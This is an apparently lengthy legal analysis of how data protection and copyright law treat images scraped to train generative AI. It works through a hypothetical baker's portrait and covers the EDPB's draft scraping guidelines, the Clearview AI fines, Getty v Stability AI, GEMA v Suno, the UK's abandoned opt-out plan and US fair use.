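The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the law, lists pictures, names and contact details among the data that identify somebody directly. Data can also identify people indirectly, if someone could reasonably link them to an individual. A photo of the baker from behind might count too, because the caption names his shop. The original footbridge photo shows nobody, so its pixels contain no personal data, but the photographer's name in its copyright field is personal data about her.

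Anyone who decides why and how to process personal data needs one of six legal bases, such as the person's consent. A copyright licence isn't one of them, so if the photographer sold the portrait to an AI company for training, the company would still need a legal basis for using the baker's face. When one organisation compiles a dataset and another trains on it, the EDPB considers each responsible for its own processing, unless they planned the work together.

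The research exception that protected LAION from Robert Kneschke's copyright claim doesn't remove a research body's need for a legal basis under the GDPR, though the GDPR makes some allowances for research. The EDPB's guidelines cover only private organisations that scrape to train generative AI. They exclude organisations that compile datasets for others without intending to train on them, which seems to describe LAION and Common Crawl. The GDPR still applies to both when they process personal data within its scope.

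### The legitimate-interest test

Consent is rarely practical, since a scraper doesn't know the people in its pictures and can't ask them. Private developers usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead. Under this legal basis, a developer has to meet three conditions:

1. It must pursue a legitimate interest, which has to be lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. Developing a commercial product can qualify. If the developer hasn't yet decided what a model is for, the EDPB recommends that it at least state whether its aim is commercial, public or scientific.
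2. It must need the personal data for that purpose, and there must be no equally effective method that intrudes less. A company that wants its generator to draw bridges could do without the baker. One that wants it to draw people needs some pictures of people, but perhaps not pictures with captions that help to identify them.
3. The interests of the people shown must not outweigh its own. The developer weighs how private the data are, how many people are affected, what could happen to them and whether they could reasonably expect this use. Children's interests carry particular weight.

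If people's interests outweigh the developer's, the developer can add safeguards that the law doesn't already require and weigh the interests again. It might skip content behind a login, remove identifying details early or let people object before collection begins.

The EDPB gives two examples of how the test might turn out. A company that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator without added safeguards fails. A company that trains a text model generally passes if it uses only freely accessible pages that people have clearly made public, limits the model's ability to repeat its training data, makes it easy for people to exercise their rights and leaves out works whose owners have opted out of text and data mining. Ignoring the photographer's copyright opt-out could therefore weaken a developer's defence against the baker.

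Neither example involves pictures. Portraits seem closer to the voice recordings, because generators can imitate both faces and voices, and the EDPB lists deepfakes among the risks to people whose data developers scrape.

### Objecting by software

When a company relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons that override the objection. People can object to direct marketing without giving a reason.

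Under Article 21(5), people who use online services may also object "by automated means using technical specifications". This looks like a privacy-law counterpart to the copyright opt-out, but it suits web browsers better than photographs, because a browser can attach a signal to each request it sends. The EDPB's website, for instance, sets no tracking cookies when it detects a Do Not Track request from a visitor's browser. The baker never visits the scraper's website, so his browser can't send it a signal. The scraper takes his photograph from the photographer's site, where he can't edit robots.txt or set a header.

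A standard signal also can't include details of anyone's particular situation, since `train-ai=n` is the same whoever sends it. The argument might work for the baker if he put the portrait on his own website with a refusal addressed to AI developers, but it would be safer to write to the developer and give his reasons.

To do that, he must first find out that the developer has his picture. The EDPB considers it good practice to publish the addresses of scraped pages in a searchable form, with collection dates. That would help him much more than the AI Act's summary of training data, which lists only the largest domains. He also has to act early, because developers can't easily remove a person's data from a trained model. The EDPB suggests that developers keep an opt-out list where people can register before their data is collected, using details that identify them on particular sites, but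 developers may choose other safeguards instead.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. One new article would require websites to accept machine-readable choices about consent and objections to direct marketing, mainly so that people could set their cookie preferences once in a browser. Another would let people object to AI developers' use of their data without giving reasons, but the rules on machine-readable choices would not cover that objection. The proposal has no legal force unless the Parliament and the Council adopt it, and they can change the text.

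### Robots.txt as evidence of what people expect

The EDPB adopted its scraping guidelines on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, which ran from 8 July to 30 October. In mid-November the EDPB's website still offered only the draft. Such guidelines aren't law, but the authorities that impose fines generally follow them.

In the draft, the EDPB asks developers to exclude websites that "clearly oppose the scraping of their content" through technical measures. It mentions robots.txt, robot authentication, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to distinguish people from software) and ai.txt, even though hardly any site uses it.

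The same signals also affect the balancing test. The EDPB thinks people who upload their data to a platform that permits scraping and tells them it may happen can reasonably expect AI developers to collect the data. They can't reasonably expect it if the platform bans scraping through robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it doesn't allow AI training on users' data. The absence of a robots.txt file doesn't amount to consent.

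This would give robots.txt some influence over whether scraping is lawful, even where nobody has reserved copyright. It would do less for the newer signals. The EDPB describes measures that aim to keep robots off the page, while the shared training token allows crawling and prohibits only training. If the photographer's site carried the token alone, a developer could argue that she hadn't objected to scraping at all. The Data Mining field in her image file has the same weakness. The EDPB could easily fix this in the final version by mentioning signals that restrict training.

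Sally-Anne Hinfey, chief legal officer of the scraping company Zyte, objects to the whole approach in *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* (Hinfey, 2026). She argues that robots.txt manages traffic and was never meant to express a person's wishes about personal data. Platforms usually write the file, so a platform can adopt a "no-AI" policy on behalf of someone who posted a picture precisely to make it public. She also argues that if the absence of robots.txt isn't consent, its presence can't be a prohibition.

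That last argument doesn't work. A developer needs a legal basis even if nobody has objected, and a refusal can still count against the developer. Hinfey also describes robots.txt as close to decisive, although the EDPB's example of a platform that bans scraping combines the file with CAPTCHAs and an express statement to users.

Her point about who controls the file is stronger. In its reasoning on expectations, the EDPB assumes that people know about a site's restrictions, but most of the artists in Liu and colleagues' survey didn't know what robots.txt was. A file that users don't know exists is weak evidence of what they expect or want. It makes more sense as a reason to skip a site.

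Hinfey also warns that a dominant platform could use a text file to shut out rivals while training on its users' pictures itself or licensing them to chosen partners. The guidelines don't cover an organisation's use of its own data, so they don't address this risk. The platform would still need its own legal basis, but that would do little to help a small competitor. Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements* quotes Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at the firm, who welcomes the greater certainty that the draft gives platforms.

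Hinfey would rather have developers anonymise what they collect. Blurring the baker's face would work well for a generator that makes images of bridges, but it would be useless for one that has to learn what faces look like.

### Clearview AI's face database

The best-known dispute over scraped photos of people concerns facial recognition, not generative AI. Clearview AI, a US company, crawls the public web for pictures of faces. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) describes how the company's software turns each face into a vector representing its features. Police forces and security agencies pay to upload a picture of a person, and the software looks for similar vectors and returns matching pictures with related data. The privacy group noyb reports that Clearview claims to have more than 60 billion photos.

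The GDPR regulates this processing more strictly than ordinary portraits. It generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people, with limited exceptions. Software creates such data when it measures a face in a photograph to recognise the person, but the photograph itself isn't biometric data. According to the EDPB, the Dutch authority found that Clearview had broken the prohibition and had no legal basis for processing the pictures.

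Four EU authorities and the British regulator fined the company:

| Country | Date of decision | Fine | Further penalty for non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | None reported |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | None reported |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | None reported |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million, imposed on 13 April 2023 |
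| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million threatened |

The EU penalties already imposed on Clearview total €95.7 million. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022) describes the Italian decision, and its *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022) describes the Greek one. According to the Hellenic DPA's *Imposition of fine on Clearview AI, Inc*, the Greek authority also banned Clearview from collecting data about people on Greek territory and ordered it to delete the data it had.

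France issued a similar order and gave Clearview two months to comply. According to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023), the company sent no proof that it had done so. IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* reports a penalty of €100,000 a day, so the additional €5.2 million corresponds to 52 days of delay. Austria's authority also found against Clearview but imposed no fine. It ordered the company to delete one complainant's data, as Biometric Update reported.

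### Why nobody has collected the fines

Article 3(2) of the GDPR explicitly extends the law to companies outside the EU that process data about people in the EU in order to offer them goods or services, or in connection with monitoring their behaviour there. Copyright law has no such provision, and the argument that the AI Act covers models trained abroad relies heavily on a recital. The authorities that fined Clearview therefore had a much clearer basis for acting against a foreign company.

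In April 2025 Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had not paid a single euro in fines. In October 2025 noyb still described Clearview as ignoring the EU authorities, and the company had challenged none of their decisions in court.

Enforcement broke down in the Greek case. Greece's foreign ministry tried to deliver the decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to collect it. The Greek authority told Solomon that it couldn't start collecting the fine because the company had no economic activity in Europe. No treaty obliges the United States to enforce a European administrative fine, and a 2021 study for the EDPB had warned that other countries might not recognise such fines. One Greek official described the penalty as a way to "name and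 shame" the company and didn't expect payment.

Clearview argues that the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it couldn't delete French residents' data because a photo doesn't reveal whether someone has French citizenship. But whether the GDPR applies depends on where people are, not on their nationality. If Clearview can't tell which of its pictures the law covers, it has a good reason to collect fewer. It told the data protection authority in Hamburg that it had deleted certain data, so it can evidently remove some pictures.

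In 2025 Italy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to help notify Clearview officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). The Dutch data protection authority warned Dutch organisations that they could face penalties for using the service, and began examining whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could be arrested if they travelled to Europe.

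These measures put pressure on people and customers within Europe's reach because the company's money is outside it. The same limit would apply to an AI developer. Solomon's experts thought the EU could hold Google, Amazon and Meta to account because they have a presence there. A generator company with an office in Paris has to take the baker's objection seriously, while one with no staff, customers or bank account in Europe can ignore it with little consequence. The AI Act's threat to take a model off the EU market wouldn't deter the second company either.

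People in the United States can sue Clearview where its assets are, but in July 2026 a US appeals court cancelled a settlement between the company and people whose photos it had used. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges considered the settlement's benefits "meager" and thought that someone representing the nationwide group should have agreed to it first.

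### Whether British law reaches Clearview

Clearview contested the British fine, so the UK courts have produced the most detailed rulings on the reach of this law. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal cancelled the decision of the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Biometric Update explains that the tribunal accepted that Clearview's activity fell within the law's territorial reach, but held that services to foreign governments were outside its subject matter.

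On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling. The judges read "monitoring" broadly, to include software that collects and sorts data that somebody may later use to profile people, even if no human is watching. A company's processing can also "relate to" monitoring that its clients carry out. The judges limited the exemption for state activities to matters that EU member states have kept under their own control, so a private company doesn't escape the law just because its customers are foreign police forces.

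This reading probably doesn't extend to ordinary image generators. A developer in Texas that trains on the baker's portrait isn't trying to profile him, and if it sells only to Americans, it isn't offering him a service. Clearview is a much easier case because its database exists to find individuals.

The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview argues that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026).

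*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dispute as presented by Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO in court. If the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, the company loses. If they find that only its clients do, they must decide whether Clearview's processing relates to that monitoring. If it does, Clearview can still argue that its work for foreign states is exempt. Privacy International replies that only states can claim this protection, not companies that sell to them.

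No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. A win for the ICO would not decide whether the fine stands, because the Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the ICO's action was justified. Even if the fine were upheld, the ICO would still need Clearview to pay or an American court to help collect it.

### When the baker and the photographer disagree

Suppose a developer in Paris wants to train an AI model on the baker's portrait, and the photographer agrees to license it. The licence covers only copyright, so if the baker objects, the developer has to stop using his picture unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. That would be hard with so many other portraits available.

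Conversely, the baker may want AI systems to know about his shop, while the photographer has refused all training. He can't lift her opt-out, so a commercial developer still needs her permission. His simplest solution is to publish a picture whose copyright he owns.

A research institute can override the photographer's opt-out, but the baker may still be able to keep his portrait out of a research dataset. Article 21(6) of the GDPR lets him object to the use of his personal data for research, unless the research is necessary for a public-interest task.

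The photographer also processes the baker's personal data when she publishes the portrait, so he could object to her as well as to the developer. They would do well to agree in writing before publication whether she may license the portrait for AI training and which opt-outs she will set.

The copy on the social platform weakens the baker's legal position less than the photographer's. His rights cover any picture that identifies him, so they still apply after the platform has stripped the metadata. The practical difficulty is finding the pictures. A content fingerprint could match resized versions of this portrait, but not a tourist's snapshot of him on the same bridge. To find every picture of him, a developer would need to run facial recognition across its whole dataset, which would mean processing biometric data about everyone else in it.

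If Clearview has collected the portrait, the French order of October 2022 already requires the company to delete the data it holds about people in France. The baker could ask Clearview whether it has his picture, but one of Solomon's reporters in the EU sent such a request and got no reply.

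## Getty Images v Stability AI and training outside the United Kingdom

Data protection law expressly covers some companies abroad, but British copyright law has no such provision for copying abroad. The picture agency Getty Images claimed that Stability AI, the English company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had trained it on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. Getty dropped this claim, the central one in its case, near the end of the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court ruled that bringing the finished model into the country was not unlawful.

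### From Getty's websites to Amazon's servers

Getty licenses photographs, illustrations and video to customers in more than 200 countries. Its websites show hundreds of millions of items, each with its own web address and a caption in the alt-text, which LAION's software looked for. The displayed pictures carry a translucent Getty Images or iStock watermark, and only paying customers receive a version without it.

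Researchers at universities in Munich and Heidelberg developed the method behind Stable Diffusion. Stability gave two of them remote access to a computer cluster that it rented from Amazon outside the UK. The training software downloaded pictures from web addresses listed in parts of LAION-5B, stored them with Amazon and loaded temporary copies into the memory of the graphics chips. The parts used for the various versions of the model list about 3 billion pictures in total. Stability admitted that "at least some" came from Getty's websites. Getty mentioned 12 million links in its letter of claim, but the judge made no finding on the number.

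### What remained at the end of the trial

Getty sued in January 2023. To win its training claim under UK copyright law, it had to prove that some of the copying took place in the UK, which Stability had always denied. Later that year, Stability asked the court to reject the claim without a trial. The judge refused, and the case went to trial in June 2025, with twelve days of hearings. Getty dropped the training claim shortly before closing arguments, explaining in a letter that the decision reflected "the impact of oral evidence".

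In a later ruling in the same case, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court dismissed the abandoned claims. But the judge had the order record that Getty had pursued them until closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. The case therefore sets no precedent on whether a company may train on other people's pictures in the UK.

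Getty also withdrew its claim that generated pictures reproduced Getty's own. Stability had blocked the prompts behind the examples in evidence, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on that claim. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of the model generated pictures with a Getty or iStock watermark. The judge could not tell how often this happened in ordinary use.

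Stability's team used a filter meant to exclude watermarked pictures from the training data for version 2 of the model. Getty could not get that version to produce an iStock watermark, although it could still get a Getty one, and the judge concluded that the filter had worked at least in part. Photographers may therefore be able to keep some pictures out of training by adding a visible watermark. Developers presumably filter out watermarked pictures because users throw away generated pictures with watermarks, and this is a stronger motive than respect for an opt-out. But a watermark also spoils the picture for everyone who visits the photographer's site.

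### Can a model be an infringing copy?

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on rules that Parliament wrote mainly for pirated goods. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a company infringes copyright if it imports an "infringing copy" for business purposes or distributes one commercially when it knows or has reason to believe that the copy is infringing. Section 27(3) extends the term to articles made abroad if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement".

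If a printer abroad produces a book of unlicensed photographs and ships it to London, a court asks whether printing it in Britain would have been unlawful. Getty wanted the judge to apply the same test to Stability's training, which ran on Amazon's computers abroad. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have involved storing Getty's pictures without a licence. Getty did not claim that the model contained its pictures, and argued that an infringing copy did not have to contain them.

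Stability replied that the law on importing covers only physical articles, not downloaded models. The judge disagreed. In 1988, electronic copies were stored on floppy disks and magnetic tape, but the Act refers to storage "in any medium", and courts normally read a statute in the light of later technology. Otherwise a company could avoid the rules on pirated copies by sending the copies over the internet.

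Stability won on its other argument, that an infringing copy must be a copy. In the main precedent, *Sony v Ball* (2004), the judge treated a memory chip as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's data. Getty emphasised a remark in the same judgment that an article becomes infringing because of how somebody made it, whether or not it keeps the copy. Mrs Justice Smith accepted that an article need not keep the copy, but thought it must have held one at some point. The finished model's weights, the numbers that determine what it generates, had never held a copy.

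She relied on expert evidence about size. The pictures in LAION-5B take up around 220 terabytes, while the weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion fit in a file of 3.44 gigabytes. Divided among the 3 billion pictures in the training lists, that leaves

3.44 × 10⁹ bytes / 3 × 10⁹ pictures ≈ 1.1 bytes per picture

which is enough for a single letter of text. The calculation shows that the model can't store all its training pictures, but it could still store a few. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of some training pictures, probably in most cases because the same picture occurred many times in the data. Getty had no evidence that this had happened to its own pictures. The ruling therefore doesn't decide what happens when a model has memorised a photograph and somebody downloads that model in Britain.

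### The dispute over "making"

Getty has a serious argument from the wording of section 27, which defines an infringing copy by how the article was made and doesn't mention what it contains. *Getty v Stability AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Carpmaels & Ransford, makes the related objection that the model could not work as it does without the copies made in training. The judge's answer to Getty was that Parliament had not chosen the word "copy" at random, so its ordinary meaning helps to explain the definition.

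The disagreement is about whether copying the pictures is part of making the model or a separate step. If a historian photocopies hundreds of articles without permission and then writes a book that quotes none of them, the photocopies infringe copyright, but hardly anyone would call the book an infringing copy. Getty could reply that the historian finishes copying before starting to write, whereas a training program loads copies into memory at every step and adjusts the weights in response. The judge accepted that the copying and the making coincide, but did not think that was enough to make the model an infringing copy. In her view, the making that counts is the production of the final file, which has never held a picture.

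Getty's lawyer warned that people could avoid copyright by doing the copying abroad and importing the results. The judge replied that Parliament can't have intended to cover a model that isn't an infringing copy. That reply is close to circular, since the parties were arguing about what counts as an infringing copy.

Under Getty's reading, a model trained legally in Japan would have become an infringing copy on arrival in Britain, because the hypothetical test does not depend on the law of the country where the training took place. UK law has no exception designed for commercial training, so businesses could no longer have safely imported most image generators trained on scraped pictures. Stability called this interpretation "exorbitant". A rule with such consequences should probably come from Parliament, not from a phrase written for pirated goods.

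Getty's reading would also not have covered models that people use on foreign servers. The judge found that a download counts as an import, and that people in the UK had downloaded the later versions of Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions. But Getty accepted that nobody imports anything by using a model on a foreign server through a website, as customers of Stability's DreamStudio service did. If Getty wins its appeal, the ruling will therefore affect companies that publish their models for download, but not those that only sell access from abroad.

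### The appeal and the American case

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. She said the meaning of "infringing copy" was a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ, and that no court had considered it for an AI model. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. According to Tobitt (2025) in the trade publication Press Gazette, Getty argues on appeal that an infringing copy doesn't require anyone to have made an actual copy.

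The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not seem to have given judgment yet. Its decision will bind the lower courts on imported models, but the appeal does not cover the training claim, which Getty abandoned.

Getty has also sued Stability in the United States, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* reports that the case is before the federal court for Northern California. Stability told the English court that it had trained the model in the United States, so the American court can consider the copies made during training.

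### Why a strict law can move the training

The case shows how a developer can escape a strict copyright law without giving up the customers of the country that passed it. The argument has five steps:

1. Copyright gives owners control over certain acts, above all copying, and each country's law covers only the acts done there.
2. Training involves copying, but the copying needs no shop, staff or audience nearby. The developer can do it wherever it can rent computers.
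3. A country that requires a licence for each picture makes training more expensive on its own territory and leaves the price elsewhere unchanged.
4. A developer that wants to avoid the expense can therefore train in a country with a looser rule.
5. The finished model then comes back as a download or a website. If the strict country's law ignores the model at that point, the developer can sell it there like any other product.

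A strict law of this kind may drive training away without giving local photographers any more control over their pictures. Lawmakers can break the chain at the last step by regulating the import of the model, its sale or its output, as the EU tries to do when it requires a copyright policy even for models trained abroad. But developers have ways around most of these rules too:

| What the law could regulate | How a developer could avoid the rule | UK copyright law after the High Court's ruling |
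|---|---|---|
| Copying for training | Train abroad | Covers only copying in the UK |
| Importing the model | Keep the model on a foreign server and sell access | Doesn't cover a model that has never stored a copy |
| Selling access to people in the UK | Leave the UK market | Has no rule on how the developer trained the model |
| Generated pictures | Block outputs that resemble a protected work | Probably covers close copies, but Getty withdrew its claim |

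A rule on selling access to models is the hardest to avoid, because a developer that leaves the market loses its customers there. It also has the greatest downside for the country that adopts it, since people there may lose access to good models.

### How easily training really moves

Stability's own project was spread across several countries. The English company paid for the computers, which were located elsewhere, while researchers in Germany ran the training and a non-profit association in Hamburg supplied the list of images. The researchers did not have to move abroad, and one of them, Robin Rombach, still worked from Germany after he became Stability's head of research. For a company that trains in a rented data centre, moving the copying to another country can be as simple as choosing a different location when it places the order.

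A developer that trains its model abroad may still copy some of the data in the UK. One of the technical experts in the case said that developers typically keep the training data on a desktop or laptop while they do the initial work on a model. If an engineer in London did this with scraped photographs, UK law would cover those copies even if the main training took place in Texas. A company can prevent this by having its engineers work on the remote machines from the start. Getty's experience suggests that copyright owners will struggle to catch companies that don't, because only the developer knows what its engineers stored. Getty failed to find the evidence it needed even after a trial with oral testimony.

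The location of the pictures hardly matters if they are on the public web, since a server in Texas can download a photograph from a website in London. It matters much more when the owner controls access. A museum might let developers work on its unpublished archive only on its own computers, which would keep the copying in the museum's country. Such an owner also has a contract to enforce, so it doesn't depend on copyright law alone. Getty's own image generator, launched in 2023 with the chip company Nvidia, was trained on Getty's licensed library.

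Buyers could discourage developers from moving training abroad by refusing models trained on unlicensed pictures, but British buyers have less reason to do so after the High Court's ruling. A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* says the ruling will comfort British companies that build products on foreign models. Some buyers will still ask about training data. An advertising agency, for instance, may prefer a generator like Getty's because it worries about lawsuits over the pictures it publishes, but buyers will often choose a cheaper model.

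It is much harder to show that companies choose where to train because of copyright. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that developers often train in the countries with the most flexible copyright laws, and expects the law to be one factor in their choice. It also calls the evidence on copyright's effect on AI development in the UK "limited and uncertain". A company may train in the United States because the chips and engineers are there, in which case it would train there even if British law were just as permissive.

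The Getty judgment doesn't settle Stability's motive for training abroad either. Stability said it used Amazon's cluster to support academic and non-profit researchers. That explains why it rented computers, but not why the computers were abroad. In an internal chat in June 2022, two months before the release, Stability's staff openly discussed the legal risk. The judge's summary mentions the possibility of training only on "public domain data", depending on "the PR/legal fight", so in that exchange, at least, the staff were considering different data rather than a different country.

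If copyright plays only a small part in where companies choose to train AI models, photographers can't expect a strict British law to prevent training that would have happened abroad anyway, and AI companies can't promise that a looser law would bring that training to Britain.

### A foreign court can follow the training

Training a model in another country changes which law applies, but not necessarily which court can hear the case. In 2026 the Munich regional court decided a case that GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, had brought against Suno, a US company whose software generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report by a branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists, explains that Suno had copied the songs at issue for training in the United States. The judges held that GEMA could sue over this in Germany, applied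 US law to the copying and found that it infringed copyright.

The German ruling for GEMA against Suno weakens the argument that developers can avoid liability by training abroad, but only in some cases. The court applied US law and found that it did not allow Suno's copying. If Suno had trained in a country whose law clearly permitted the copying, the court would have had to accept that. Suno had also bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get the songs, which many scrapers of public photographs don't need to do. And GEMA relied on German legislation about collecting societies, so a German court might not hear a case brought by a photographer acting alone.

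The UK Supreme Court held in 2011, in a dispute over *Star Wars* helmets, that English courts may decide foreign copyright claims against a defendant based in England. Stability is an English company, so Getty could probably have asked the High Court to apply US law to the training. Instead, it relied on UK copyright there and took its American claims to the United States.

The Munich court also decided that Suno's model contained copies of the songs, because users could get the originals out of it. It compared this with a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but is still a copy. The conflict with the Getty judgment is smaller than The Freelance suggests when it says the ruling directly contradicts it, because Getty had not claimed that its pictures were in the model, while GEMA had evidence that its songs were. An English owner who could make a model reproduce a photograph might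 well persuade an English judge that the model contains a copy.

### Britain's plan for an opt-out

The UK's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company generally needs a licence to copy pictures in Britain for commercial training. *How can AI and copyright co-exist?*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, treats licensing as currently mandatory.

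Governments have twice tried to relax this rule. After a consultation in 2021, the Conservative government decided to allow mining for any purpose, including commercial AI training, with no way for owners to opt out, as Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024) recalls. It later dropped the plan. The Labour government tried a compromise. Its consultation, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and set out four options:

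| Option | What would change | Would an opt-out matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hardly, since commercial training already needs a licence |
| 1 | A licence required in all cases | No |
| 2 | A broad exception for data mining | No |
| 3 | A broad exception for data mining, with an opt-out and more openness about training data | Yes |

The government preferred option 3, which would have allowed commercial training unless the owner had opted out in machine-readable form, as Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive does. The government hoped to attract AI developers to Britain while giving owners a way to refuse or to sell licences.

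The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reports that just 3% supported the government's preferred option. That figure doesn't measure public opinion, because most responses came from the creative industries and many repeated template letters from campaigning organisations. Many creators thought that an exception would reduce the value of their work and that an opt-out would be impractical. Some AI companies and researchers also disliked the plan, because other countries had looser rules and an opt-out would make Britain less attractive.

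The second group's objection was reasonable if the aim was to bring training to Britain. A developer who can train abroad without checking for opt-outs gains little by moving to a country that requires the check. The government could have answered this objection by choosing option 2, but copyright owners would then have lost even the opt-out. A compromise too loose for photographers and too strict for developers who could train abroad would probably have achieved little for either.

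The plan also complicated the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which went back and forth between the two Houses of Parliament because of the dispute over AI, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026). The Houses settled the dispute by requiring the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026.

In its report, which met the deadline, the government says it no longer prefers a broad exception with an opt-out. It cites the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and the speed of change in AI and in other countries' laws. It doesn't endorse any other option. DLA Piper (2026) concludes that there is now no proposal for a copyright exception for AI training. The government may still consider alternatives, and Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright* mentions a narrower exception for certain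 kinds of use.

The government also doesn't plan to regulate opt-out signals for now. It notes that the existing tools don't meet all owners' needs and that developers don't always comply with them, but it intends to support best practice and let the market develop the standards. Some respondents wanted UK copyright law to apply to models trained overseas, but the government says only that it will monitor global developments and court decisions on such models.

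### The footbridge photo in Britain

The photographer in Lyon holds copyright in the UK as well as in France, so she could rely on UK law if someone copied her picture there. If a London company downloaded the footbridge photo to a server in Britain to train a commercial image generator, it would need her permission whether or not she had opted out. The same is true of the copy on the social platform, even though it has lost its metadata and the platform's robots.txt may admit every crawler. The company would have to show that she, or someone she had authorised, had licensed the picture.

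The Lyon photographer would also find it easier than Getty did to prove ownership, because she took the picture herself and has kept the copyright. Getty failed to prove that it owned two of the sample pictures, both taken at a cricket ground in Australia, because its records listed the photographer's employer as a company that did not exist when he was hired.

A university researcher in London can copy the photo for a non-commercial study without the photographer's permission, even if the photographer has opted out. The photographer could keep the picture out of the study only by blocking access to it, and the same is true for research bodies in the EU.

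She is worst off if the London company rents servers in Texas. If none of its staff stored the picture in the UK, she has no claim there over the training, even though the company, its managers and many of its customers are in London. If the company then releases the model for download in the UK, the High Court's ruling protects it unless the model has stored her photo. A model is unlikely to have stored a picture that exists in only two places online, because models mostly memorise pictures that occur many times in the training data.

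The opt-out could serve as evidence if the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's reading. An importer is liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that the copy was infringing. Stability's knowledge was easy to establish, partly because its model reproduced Getty's watermarks. The photographer's picture has no watermark, but an opt-out in the file or the header would make it harder for a developer to claim it had no reason to think she objected.

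Under the exception the government planned and then abandoned, only her opt-out would have protected the copy on her own site from commercial training in Britain. A company could have used the platform's copy unless the law had required it to look for her refusal elsewhere. She is better off without the exception, at least for the platform's copy.

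## Opt-outs under the law of the United States, Japan and Singapore

Developers that train outside the EU and Britain often do so in the United States, where judges decide case by case whether copying for AI was lawful. Japan and Singapore have statutes that allow companies to copy works for data analysis. Unlike under Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive, an opt-out by itself does not remove a work from the copyright exception in any of the three countries. It can still matter indirectly, for example as evidence of what a developer knew.

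### Why fair use doesn't depend on permission

American copyright law has no exception written for text and data mining. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence for some kinds of unlicensed copying. Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025), lawyers writing about an AI case, list the four factors that a judge has to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
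2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
4. the likely effect on the potential market for the work

The judge weighs the fair use factors together without a formula. Much of the argument is usually about whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or has a different purpose from the original.

The US statute's list of fair use factors doesn't include the copyright owner's wishes. In *Campbell v Acuff-Rose* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew had asked for permission to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and released its version after the music publisher refused. The Supreme Court held that the refusal didn't count against the group, because a fair use needs no permission. An opt-out is a refusal given in advance, so a developer can make the same argument for ignoring a noai header.

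Some American copyright owners don't want the law to require developers to respect opt-outs, because that might imply that images without one are free to use. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a May 2025 report, calling an opt-out rule inconsistent with the principle that users need consent. The Office also thought that some uses of works for training may be fair and others not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes.

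### The training cases so far

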